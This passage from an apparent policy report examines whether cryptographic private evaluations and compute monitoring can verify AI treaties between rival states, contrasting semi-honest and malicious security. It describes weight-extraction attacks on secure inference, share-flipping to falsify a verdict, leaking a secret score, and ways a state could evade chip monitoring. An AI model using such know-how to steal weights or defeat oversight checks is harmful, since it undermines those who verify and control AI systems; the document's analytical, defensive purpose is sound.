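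According to the slides, the attack also worked on networks 100 times deeper and with 60 times as many parameters. The depth figure is doubtful, because *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) lists a maximum depth of 10 layers for this attack and 4 for the method of Carlini and colleagues. Either way, these networks were tiny compared with the models two states would want to test in 2026.

### Later work on the attack

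Chen and Fan also made the attack work with only the winning label, which is all that many services return. The 2021 version needs the network's score for every possible answer. In their method, the client first finds a case in which two labels are exactly tied, then adds a growing shift to one hidden number just before a ReLU. If the number is −4, a shift of 3 has no effect, because the ReLU still outputs 0. Once the shift exceeds 4, the ReLU's output becomes positive and breaks the tie, which tells the client that the number is −4.

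To recover the weights from the hidden numbers, the client adds a large negative shift before each ReLU, which sets nearly all the inputs of a layer to zero. Each output of the layer then depends on only one unknown weight, which the client finds by subtraction and division. In tests on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11.7 million parameters, the method took about 46 queries per parameter, and the average error in the weights was about 0.004 percent. Stealing the whole network would take more than 500 million queries.

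Chen and Fan note that the attack does not work if the whole network runs inside one garbled circuit or under fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, because the client then cannot alter the values passed between layers. They thought that shuffling these values would make the attack harder only by a constant factor. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes how an adversarial client can extract a language model's weights even when the intermediate values shown to the client are shuffled. It reports tests on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. The extracted weights closely approximate the originals except for the order of their rows and columns.

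Lehmkuhl and colleagues responded with a protocol that detects altered shares, and *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues) and *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of protection more efficient. Brüggemann and colleagues took the attack to show more generally that semi-honest protocols which limit a cheater to additive errors still fail to keep a model's weights from a malicious client.

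New designs can give a malicious party new ways to cheat. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) presents a system in which the client enters a hidden state (the list of numbers that a layer produces) instead of the text that older systems expect. A semi-honest client enters the right numbers, but a malicious one could enter numbers that no text would produce and potentially learn about the weights from the response. The paper proposes extra proofs to prevent this. *SONNI* (2025) describes an undetectable theft in which the client works with a third party whose server runs the encrypted model. A State C that secretly sided with State B would pose a similar danger.

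### What a verifier state could take

In a private evaluation, State A acts as the server and State B as the client. How much a dishonest State B could extract depends mainly on what the test reveals.

If State B receives only one verdict for all 200 questions, it cannot copy the model this way. In the protocols that Genkin and colleagues describe, a cheater learns only the output of the altered computation, which here is a single bit. State B would need almost 190 million runs to copy even a network as small as ResNet-18, with 16 bits per weight, and State A would refuse long before that.

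The danger grows if State B sees more of the model's output. A language model scores each of the tens of thousands of words and word fragments that could come next. If State B received all these scores, each query could give it tens of thousands of equations about the weights. State A therefore has another reason to insist on a single yes-or-no answer, and it should also insist on a fixed number of runs.

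But even one bit per run can be useful. Suppose State B wants to know the model's exact score, which the agreement keeps secret. Before the comparison with 60, each state holds a share of the number of correct answers. State B adds 10 to its share, so the comparison now shows whether the true score is below 50. State B can find the exact score, anywhere from 0 to 200, in at most eight runs by choosing each shift based on the previous result. Some of these runs will give wrong verdicts, and State A's model may be judged over the limit when its score was within it.

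A defence that stops only a cheating client would protect State A's weights, but State A, as the server, could still flip its share of the verdict.

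## Can states be expected to follow the agreed protocol?

None of these attacks matters if State A and State B both run the protocol as agreed. A defender of the semi-honest model can give five reasons why they would. Engineers from both states have checked the code. A treaty obliges both states to run it. A state that cheated would risk being discovered and damaging its reputation. Finally, both states signed the treaty because they wanted its benefits.

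*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) describes the semi-honest model as suitable only for parties that "essentially trust each other" and mainly need protection against accidental leaks. Rival states don't trust each other, so the five reasons would have to replace trust.

### Why a state might comply, and why it might not

Engineers from both countries could spend a year checking every line of the test software and learn what it does, but State B still wouldn't know whether State A's computers were running it. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager (2025) separates two tasks that are both called verification. A developer checking its own system can examine it however it likes. An outside verifier is checking a system that someone else operates, and the operator only signals that it complies. In the running example, the signals are State A's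 messages, and State B can't tell a flipped share from an honest one.

The legal argument works for hospitals, but the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between two states only if both consent, and it has no police who could enter a data centre. National law could fill part of this gap. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs, with each country's law requiring laboratories and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records. Such a law helps if a company deceives its government, but not if the government itself tells the company to cheat.

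Governments also care about their reputations, and Aumann and Lindell list diplomacy among the settings where being caught cheating would be too embarrassing to risk. But this deters a state only if other countries would believe the accusation. After an ordinary run of a semi-honest protocol, State B has only a list of random-looking numbers, and State A can say that State B made them up. Outsiders likewise had to decide whom to believe when China denied the American accusations of distillation.

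Fear of discovery is a weak deterrent for a similar reason. Satellites might detect a hidden missile, but they cannot detect an altered share. A spy or a defecting engineer could still expose State A, but it could reduce that risk by telling very few people, since changing one number in one program does not take a large team.

That leaves the shared interest in the treaty, which Daley argues verification cannot create. In Daley's example, both countries want early warning of each other's advances. This is plausible as long as neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that expects this would weaken its own position by warning the other.

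A state's interest in following an agreement can also change. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up. A protocol that is safe only while both sides value the agreement could become unsafe during a crisis, when a false answer would do the most harm.

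Even a state that wants the treaty to last may cheat, because it might do best if the treaty restrains only its rival. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adds that weak verification gives states a motive to cheat first, in case the other side is about to.

### How states have cheated

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the nuclear material it declared. In the 1980s it built uranium enrichment plants that it did not declare. IAEA inspectors kept checking the declared material and found it where Iraq said it was. The enrichment programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying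 enrichment equipment away, and in July Iraq admitted that the programme existed. According to Baker, Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

In May 1992 North Korea falsified the amount of plutonium it declared to the IAEA, saying that it had separated about 90 grams, all in one operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped samples from the equipment and had them analysed. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated several operations between 1989 and 1991, which meant that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

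Iraq and North Korea both broke an agreement for strategic gain while inspectors were working in the country, but neither case is a good match for the attacks on MPC. Their false declarations correspond to false inputs, which even a maliciously secure protocol would accept. North Korea's refusal to open the waste sites corresponds to an abort. The equivalent of deviating from the protocol would be interfering with the inspection itself, for example by altering a sample after the inspectors have collected it.

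A well-known case of that kind is the drug testing at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Russia, the host, had ratified an international convention against doping, and a Russian-run laboratory tested the athletes' urine. The sample bottles had caps that were supposed to break if anyone removed them, but Richard McLaren, a law professor who investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency, concluded that Russia's security service had found a way to remove them intact. At night, staff passed bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall, and others replaced the doped Russian athletes' urine with clean urine the athletes had given months earlier. The laboratory then tested the substituted urine and correctly reported that it was clean.

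The scheme became public in 2016 because the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had moved to the United States and described it to the *New York Times*. McLaren's team then found scratches inside the caps and salt levels that no human body could produce. Russia denied that the state had run a doping programme. The laboratory had an agreed procedure, tamper-evident seals and international observers. Two states might rely on similar protections in a data centre, where the lead in AI at stake would be worth much more than medals.

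Baker's survey of nuclear treaties is more favourable. The strongest verification system of each type has had no known major failure, and it detected the few known attempts at serious violations. The failures happened under weaker systems, especially an early version of the IAEA's inspections that concentrated on declared sites. The true record may be worse, because undetected violations can't be counted. The successful systems also did not depend on the inspected state's good behaviour. Inspectors measured missiles and uranium themselves, and used satellites and radar to look for what the state had not declared.

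### Satellites that might collide

Cryptographers have already designed computations for governments that keep secrets from each other. In February 2009 an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a Russian one, Cosmos 2251. According to Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions*, predictions based on data from ground telescopes had shown a miss, but instrument data from even one of the satellites would have led to a different prediction. Operators don't share such data because it could reveal what their satellites can do. From 2010 the US military research agency DARPA therefore had cryptographers develop MPC protocols that calculate the risk of a collision without revealing either orbit.

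*High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu et al., 2016) presents a protocol that two satellite operators can use to compute the probability of a collision. The abstract describes a setting in which the players "are not assumed to be semi-honest", but later states that the security proof covers the semi-honest setting. The proof therefore assumes that both operators follow the protocol. To protect against cheating, they can add message authentication codes, which are tags that expose altered numbers.

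This distinction easily gets lost when others describe the idea. Scientific American explains that the protocol is public, so every operator can write its own software and there is "no need for all parties to trust one another". But an operator can also write software that cheats. Cybernetica's product page for a similar tool, *Estimate satellite collision probability on encrypted trajectories*, advertises that it "helps achieve trust among nation states" but doesn't specify whether the tool withstands malicious parties.

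Both satellite operators have good reason to want the right answer, because one that falsifies the result may lose its own satellite. This supports the semi-honest model for correctness but not for privacy, since an operator might still deviate from the protocol to find out where a rival's spy satellite is going. The argument fails completely for the AI test, because State A may benefit from a wrong answer.

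In *The Final Security Frontier*, Brandon, Stillman and colleagues recommend semi-honest protocols for partners on a common mission and malicious security for "untrustworthy or uncooperative" organisations that might attack the protocol. Two states checking each other's most valuable AI models clearly belong in the second group. The paper's two-satellite calculation for avoiding collisions took 7.38 seconds in the semi-honest model. A joint inspection of an object by three satellites took 0.28 seconds in the semi-honest model and 2.7 seconds in the malicious one.

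### Warheads that might be fake

Nuclear physicists have worked on a problem closer to the AI test. Future treaties may require states to dismantle individual warheads, and an inspector would have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. The host could gain by presenting a fake and keeping the real one, just as State A could gain by entering a different model.

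In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston require an inspection system to reject a fake warhead with high probability, whatever the host does to deceive it. They also expect the host to keep the equipment between inspections, when the host could tamper with it.

They illustrate the method with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, he can be fairly confident that the bags do too, but he cannot tell how much of each total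 came from a bag. To hide a difference between the bags, Alice would have to prepare one pair of buckets with an offsetting difference. If Bob picks at random, he leaves that pair unchecked only one time in ten.

*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) describes a version with radiographs, which are images made with X-rays or neutrons. The host records a negative of the warhead's image on film and seals the film in an envelope. The inspector and host then expose the film again through the warhead. If the warhead matches the negative, the two images cancel out and the inspector sees only an even grey.

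Suppose the host claims that 25 objects match a reference warhead, but one of them is a fake. It prepares 26 negatives and has to make one of them match the fake. The inspector pairs the negatives with the objects at random, so the fake gets the matching negative only one time in 26. The host therefore has a 96 percent chance of getting caught. A mismatch also leaves an image on the film, which may reveal part of the design that the host wanted to hide.

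Philippe and colleagues also consider a "curious or malicious" inspector who tries to steal the design. In one scheme, the inspector brings a single-use measuring device that shows only pass or fail. The host operates it inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals and commits to the results before showing them to the inspector. The host may then take the device apart, and it reveals the results once it is satisfied that the inspector had not rigged the device. If the host supplied the device instead, it could build in a hidden switch. Philippe and colleagues therefore ask who has the equipment last before an inspection, a question that applies equally to the computers in a private evaluation.

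The warhead verification protocols assume that either side may cheat, while the satellite protocol's main proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol. The warhead protocols are the better precedent for AI verification, where one side can also gain from a false result and the other from a stolen secret.

### The case against assuming the worst

Designing for every imaginable deviation can make verification so slow, expensive or intrusive that the states never agree on it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that no scientist had calculated either. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China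 will never trust each other on AI*, calls perfect verification impossible and would settle for making cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that complying is the rational choice.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay with the nuclear-policy specialist James McKeon, argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. But governments struggle to ignore the worst case when a technology could do great harm, and uncertainty about a rival's capabilities makes it even harder. American planners, for example, never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Panda and McKeon add that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. On this view, a modest protocol that both governments sign could do more good than a perfect one that they reject.

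This is a strong argument for accepting imperfect verification, but it gives little support for relying on semi-honest protocols. With seven inspections a year, a violator faces a risk of being caught that it can estimate and may not want to take, whereas a state that flips its share in a semi-honest protocol may face no such risk. State B can stop planning for the worst only if it has reason to believe the protocol's answer. If State A can produce a "yes" at will, that answer is little better as evidence than a public statement by State A.

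Semi-honest protocols are still useful. If both states follow the protocol during the test, it protects each state's secrets from anyone who later obtains the other's records, including a future government less friendly than the one that signed the treaty.

Semi-honest protocols could also be used for practice. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Two states could try out a semi-honest protocol on an old model and a set of harmless questions, where cheating would gain them almost nothing. Their engineers would learn to work together, though they could not infer from a successful trial how either state would behave when the stakes were high.

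### Catching cheats some of the time

Aumann and Lindell propose a middle position called covert security. A party may cheat and may even succeed, but the other side catches any attempt with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In the strongest version of the definition, a cheater that gets caught learns nothing about the other side's secrets.

Whether this deters a state depends on what the state stands to gain and lose. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, work this out for a party that wants the best average result. Let H be the value to State A of an honest run, S the value of cheating successfully and F the value of getting caught. Cheating is worth εF + (1 − ε)S on average, so State A does better by being honest if

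ε > (S − H) / (S − F).

The following values are invented, but they show how much the required probability can vary.

| Situation | S | H | F | Required ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain, only State B knows who cheated | 100 | 10 | −80 | 50% |
| Modest gain, State B can prove it to the world | 100 | 10 | −800 | 10% |
| Decisive gain, only State B knows who cheated | 1,000 | 10 | −80 | 92% |
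| Decisive gain, State B can prove it to the world | 1,000 | 10 | −800 | 55% |

Proof matters because, under ordinary covert security, when State B catches State A cheating, it cannot prove this to anyone else. State B could have fabricated the record, so a third country cannot tell who is lying. Asharov and Orlandi therefore add a certificate that State B can publish after it catches State A. Anyone can check the certificate, it does not reveal State B's secrets, and State B cannot forge one to frame an honest State A. This requires State A to sign its messages.

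The protocol must also prevent State A from avoiding detection by stopping the run. If State A could see which of its messages State B was about to check, it could shut down its computers and blame a power cut. In Asharov and Orlandi's protocol, State A must send its answers to every possible check through oblivious transfer, so it does not learn which check State B chose. It can still quit before sending them, but only without knowing whether State B would have caught it.

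A certificate deters State A only if State A believes that other countries will respond to its publication with something State A wants to avoid, such as sanctions or the end of the agreement. The treaty would have to provide for these consequences. A government that expects a decisive advantage from cheating may accept the risk anyway. Covert security then leaves the honest state exposed, because a cheating state that escapes detection may obtain the other side's entire input. If State B obtained State A's weights this way, no later penalty could make them secret again.

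## Which private evaluation designs assume that both sides run the agreed protocol?

Several organisations have built systems for private evaluation, and in 2026 two testers used one on a commercial AI model whose owner keeps its weights secret. The designers had companies, hospitals and publishers of AI tests in mind, not rival states. Every design relies on somebody to behave as agreed, whether the model's owner, the tester, a chip maker or both sides at once. State A and State B would need to know who that is before adopting a design.

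### Five arrangements on one platform

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source platform of the same name from Microsoft Research India, designed to keep test questions out of AI training data. Once a model has trained on the questions, a good score no longer shows what it can do. The platform offers five ways to run a private test, which differ in who can read the secrets and who could spoil the test by misbehaving.

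| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can read the questions | Whose conduct the test relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester sends questions to the owner's interface | Owner | Owner and tester | Owner |
| The tester runs an openly published model | Everyone | Tester | Tester |
| A third party runs the test | Owner and third party | Tester and third party | Third party |
| A TEE runs the test | Owner | Tester | Makers of the chip and of the software in it |
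| Owner and tester use MPC | Owner | Tester | Owner and tester |

A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected region of a chip that runs agreed code, hides the data from the machine's owner and signs a statement of what it ran. The MPC arrangement uses EzPC, Microsoft's software for secure computation, which requires both sides to know the model's architecture, meaning the type and layout of its layers. A TEE can keep the architecture hidden.

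Rajore and colleagues write that EzPC lets parties compute on private data "without trusting any entity or each other in the computation", and that no one can learn anything except the results unless someone breaks the underlying cryptography. But in the next paragraph they acknowledge that the most efficient systems, including EzPC, typically assume that participants "execute the protocol code given to them faithfully". They call this semi-honest behaviour and mention that other systems don't assume it.

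Both statements can appear in one paper because "trust" has two meanings. State A doesn't have to trust anyone with its weights, since EzPC never reveals them to another party, but it must trust State B to run EzPC as written. The promise about cryptography depends on the same condition, because a party that deviates may learn more than the results without breaking any cryptography.

A policy adviser who remembered only the first statement could wrongly conclude that EzPC suits parties with no trust in each other. EzPC uses MPC, the only arrangement in the table that relies on both sides to follow the protocol. If a third party runs the test, State A cannot alter the score after handing over its model. With EzPC, State A could flip its share of the verdict without State B noticing.

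The assumption that both sides run the agreed protocol is reasonable for TRUCE's purpose. The owner and the tester both agree to each test, and the platform publishes the result on a leaderboard. The main worry is that questions end up in training data by accident. Rajore and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models by testing the models in the usual way. EzPC prevents such leaks, but each test ran more than 200 times slower with it than with a TEE.

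### Testing a model through its owner's interface

Outside testers usually reach a secret model through an interface that its owner runs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that this leaves the tester poorly protected. They write P for the information that a party wants to keep private and R for the information that it requires from the other side, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists if

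P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

which means that each side requires something the other wants to hide. In the running example, State B needs to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, and State A may want to conceal this. State A may want to check that the questions really concern biological weapons, but State B cannot show it the questions without giving them away.

The model's owner can read every question, so the tester has to rely on the owner's promise not to record the questions or train on them. Some testers withhold their best questions instead. To evaluate OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, the organisers used a "semi-private" set of questions and kept the fully private set off OpenAI's servers.

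An owner willing to deviate from the protocol can also swap models. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company may benefit from submitting one version for testing and selling another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about the model. This helps only if the owner cannot attach the same number to a different model, so State B would still want State A to commit to its weights.

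Customers already get models that differ from the advertised ones. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of AI services, describes a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that sold access to Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. At 11 of 31 access points, the answers followed a different statistical pattern from those of the published weights. Some of the companies may only have compressed the models to save money. The auditors could detect the difference because they had the real weights. With a closed model, a customer can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but cannot show that the first model was the advertised one.

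Bucknall and colleagues find that proposals for secure outside evaluation rarely consider the evaluator's privacy. Zero-knowledge proofs in their usual form don't protect it either. State A could prove that a committed model scored below 60 without revealing any weights, but it would need State B's questions to compute the model's answers and construct the proof.

### Tests inside a protected chip

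A TEE, also called a secure enclave, can protect both sides' secrets without assuming that either side is semi-honest. In a step called attestation, the chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. State A and State B each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on before they send in the encrypted weights and questions. If State A had changed one line of the program, the fingerprint would be different, and State B could withhold its questions.

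OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small rehearsal with no real secrets. It used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's confidential questions. The test ran on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

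A researcher first wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and data, which had the right format but invented contents. Both organisations then read the program, approved it and signed it, without seeing each other's real files. The chip ran it and sent the results to the researcher, and the enclave shut down. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which Anthropic would want to hide in a real test. Creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, including just over one minute for the transfers and computation.

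Once Anthropic and the institute had approved the program, neither had to trust the other to run it properly. They relied on their own reading of the code, on the chip, and on NVIDIA and Microsoft, which ran the services that checked the attestation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that someone else could have run these services, but the parties have to trust whoever does.

The 2026 pilots used real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model from Google DeepMind. The model again ran on an H100, this time in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, which no model had processed before. These questions resembled State B's test because they covered subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.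 Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that neither tester could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

AVERI saw the answers because its staff decrypted and graded them. State A would probably refuse to let a rival see the answers, since the rival could use them for distillation. State A would want the grading to happen inside the chip as well, so that only the verdict came out.

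Another difficulty arises when neither side wants to publish all of its code. If State B cannot read State A's software, that software might copy the questions and send them out. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that a tool confirms what the hidden parts can do. The hidden parts may call only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and no function on the list can send data out of the enclave. This did not fully work in the pilot. Gemini relied on Google's own functions, which the engineers could not replace with open ones in time, so some of the code was neither inspected nor restricted to the list. Google told AVERI, which accepted the risk.

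Trask, Messing and colleagues explain that the cloud company and the chip maker could break their design's guarantees by colluding, and that users must judge whether the two have enough reason to do so. In the pilots, the cloud company, Google, also owned the model. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not fully rebuild Google's system software to check its fingerprint, because each build includes private signing keys. A state in Google's position could in principle vouch for software that it had secretly changed, and State B would have no independent way to check.

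These weaknesses are in the pilots more than in the general design, which lets every participant check the attestation for itself and have the software rebuilt from its source code. Trask, Messing and colleagues plan to work on these weaknesses. But two rival states would still have to agree on a chip. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, which supplied the protected hardware for the pilots, are American companies, and the United States might accept their signatures more readily than China would. A state with a chip in its own building could also attack it physically.

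### What secure inference systems assume

A private evaluation without a TEE would probably build on research into secure inference, which means running a trained model on data that the model's owner cannot read. The best count of this field's assumptions is in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), which covers 62 transformer inference systems published between 2022 and 2026 and excludes those that rely only on TEEs. Of these, 55 (89 percent) assume semi-honest parties, 4 allow for malicious ones, and 3 have unclear assumptions. Yet 49 of the 62 are meant to protect both the client's data and the owner's model.

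"Semi-honest" alone does not describe what a system assumes. Most of the 62 systems involve only two sides, but 12 use several servers or an additional helper, who must not collude with anyone. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of systems and found that 1,422 pairs differ in the kind of attacker they allow for or in the set-up of the parties. Only 406 pairs include a system outside the semi-honest group, so at least 1,016 of the mismatches are between two semi-honest systems that differ in the set-up of the parties.

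Individual papers usually state their assumption clearly, often by convention. *DegreeSpar* (2026), which speeds up secure inference by skipping some calculations, uses what it calls the "standard two-party semi-honest adversary model", taken from earlier systems including Gazelle and CrypTFlow2. The convention has continued even though Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed in 2021 that a cheating client can steal the weights from several systems, including these two.

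*EncFormer* (2026) combines MPC with homomorphic encryption. The client creates the encryption keys and keeps the secret one, so only the client can decrypt. The paper's threat model assumes that "both parties follow the protocol", and its security theorem covers only this case.

*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes the server in the common two-party setting as "untrusted, semi-honest". As with the two statements about EzPC, these terms are compatible because the client does not trust the server to see its data but does trust it to run the right computation.

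With homomorphic encryption, the score depends more on this assumption than the secrecy of the questions does. Suppose State B encrypts its questions, and State A runs its model on the encrypted text and returns encrypted answers. Even if State A deviates, it cannot read the questions as long as it learns nothing about what State B finds on decrypting the answers. But it can run a weaker model or otherwise produce wrong answers, and the encryption will not reveal this. The encryption also does not stop State B from learning about the model through its answers. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* leaves such attacks to separate defences.

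A system can have further assumptions that are easier to overlook. For example, in *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), from researchers at Huawei and the Technical University of Berlin, the client splits its data between two servers, which run the model together. *FuseFSS* assumes "semi-honest corruption of at most one party", so the servers must follow the protocol and must not pool what they know. It also assumes that a dealer prepares random numbers and keys for both servers beforehand. By default it treats the model's weights as public, although the method also works with weights that the servers hold as secret shares.

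The ban on collusion would cause little trouble if State A and State B ran one server each, since neither would want to help the other. The dealer would be a bigger problem, because it could side with either state. Suppose the servers are processing a hidden value of 7 on the clock with 101 positions, and the dealer has chosen a random mask of 60 and given each server a share of it. The servers add the mask to the value and reveal the sum, 67, which they need for the next step. Neither server can work out the value from the sum, because neither knows the mask. But if the dealer told State B the mask, State B could subtract it from 67 and get 7. A state that got all the masks from the dealer could read every intermediate value that the servers reveal in this form.

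Ma and colleagues call their dealer "conceptual" and focus on the speed of the main computation, without specifying who the dealer would be. A cloud company could use a separate department or an outside contractor. State A and State B would have to either find a neutral party, which MPC was supposed to make unnecessary, or replace the dealer with another protocol between themselves.

The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, which treated a refusal to send data as harmless, associates the semi-honest model with situations in which the parties have "a foundational level of trust". It also acknowledges that existing systems are less resistant to malicious attacks. Ma and colleagues mention one exception, SHARK, which uses the same basic technique as FuseFSS but also withstands parties that deviate from the protocol.

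Researchers have paid more attention to providers that read data than to providers that lie about results. Zhou and colleagues observe that work on cryptographic inference assumes a "curious" provider. They collected 70 studies of attacks and measurements, found only two that examine providers that misreport what they serve, and concluded that the threat of a dishonest service "remains almost unstudied". State B faces this threat when State A wants a false "yes".

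### Where the assumption gets lost

A summary for a wider audience can leave out an assumption that the original work states clearly. Microsoft's *EzPC*, a public account of the software that TRUCE later used, presents a test much like the one in the running example. Its diagram shows a test of whether a model's accuracy on a secret test set is above 70 percent. In a real trial, researchers used EzPC to test a Stanford model for detecting lung diseases on 500 chest X-rays from another institution, without either side revealing its data.

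According to the account, "mathematical guarantees ensure that only random bits are exchanged", but it omits that these guarantees assume both sides follow the protocol. It also includes the hope that legal agreements and legislation will come to reflect that organisations no longer need to share their data for such calculations. Omitting the assumption about following the protocol may do little harm to hospitals and software vendors that have signed a contract. But a legislator who applied the same claim to parties with a strong reason to cheat would be relying on a guarantee that EzPC does not give.

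Google's announcement of the 2026 pilots, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google can "cryptographically verify" that the questions and the model both remain private. It recommends the method for highly sensitive tests, including tests by government bodies. But the assurance depends on a different assumption, about the conduct of the chip maker and of Google itself, which the announcement does not explain. The technical report it refers to does, but an official who read only the announcement would miss it.

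Even specialists can lose the distinction when they summarize their findings. Zhou and colleagues specify in the text of their review that cryptographic inference deals with a curious provider. But their overview table lists eight such protocols as cryptographic protection against the "provider or intermediary", and an earlier table includes substituting models and misreporting usage among that attacker's typical aims. A reader who saw only the tables could think that these protocols prevent a provider from swapping models.

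Other sources never stated the assumption. Das and colleagues could not determine the threat model of three of their 62 systems. OpenMined introduces its pilots by saying that homomorphic encryption and MPC have long promised cooperation without shared data. It does not say who has to behave honestly for this to work, though the remark is made in passing and the pilots themselves used TEEs.

It is hard to find official policy documents that recommend MPC or homomorphic encryption for testing AI without naming a security model. The clearest examples come from companies and non-profits that promote the technology and hope to influence policy. One likely reason official examples are scarce is that governments have not yet asked for assurance that would raise the question of which security model to use. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the European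 Union's AI Act, the American NIST framework and China's rules for generative AI. None requires providers to let customers verify which model answered their questions.

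## Which compute-monitoring designs depend on the monitored state's good behaviour?

A private evaluation covers only the model that State A submits, and State A may be training a more dangerous one in the same building. Several research groups have therefore proposed monitoring the AI chips. State A would declare what its large data centres compute, and State B would check that the declarations are true and that the chips did nothing else. The main overviews of the field expect the monitored state to cheat, whereas EzPC and most secure inference systems assume that every party follows the protocol.

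### A cheating state in the threat model

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask readers to imagine attacks by the most capable states, which hold the chips and may spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Some methods need State A to participate, for instance by letting inspectors count chips, but they do not assume that State A tells the truth. The aim is to make violations far more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise call a method internationally effective only if it works against states determined to hide violations.

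Harack, Trager and colleagues are less direct in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They make four pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres and that treaties may have to cover even military uses of AI. A cheating state is not among the four, but they consider one when discussing tampering, where they warn that tamper resistance is very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend heavily on breaking it.

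However, a design made with cheating in mind can still fail to withstand it. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. State B must check that work took place as declared, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. State A has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to cover all four tasks. One uses features inside the chips, two use external devices (network taps and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and spies). Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

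Relying on these technical components means assuming good behaviour again. "Semi-honest" describes a party that sends the messages a protocol prescribes, so it applies to hardware only by analogy. The corresponding assumption is that State A leaves a chip, meter or cable as the inspectors last saw it, and that the manufacturer built the hardware as designed.

### Chips that report on their owner

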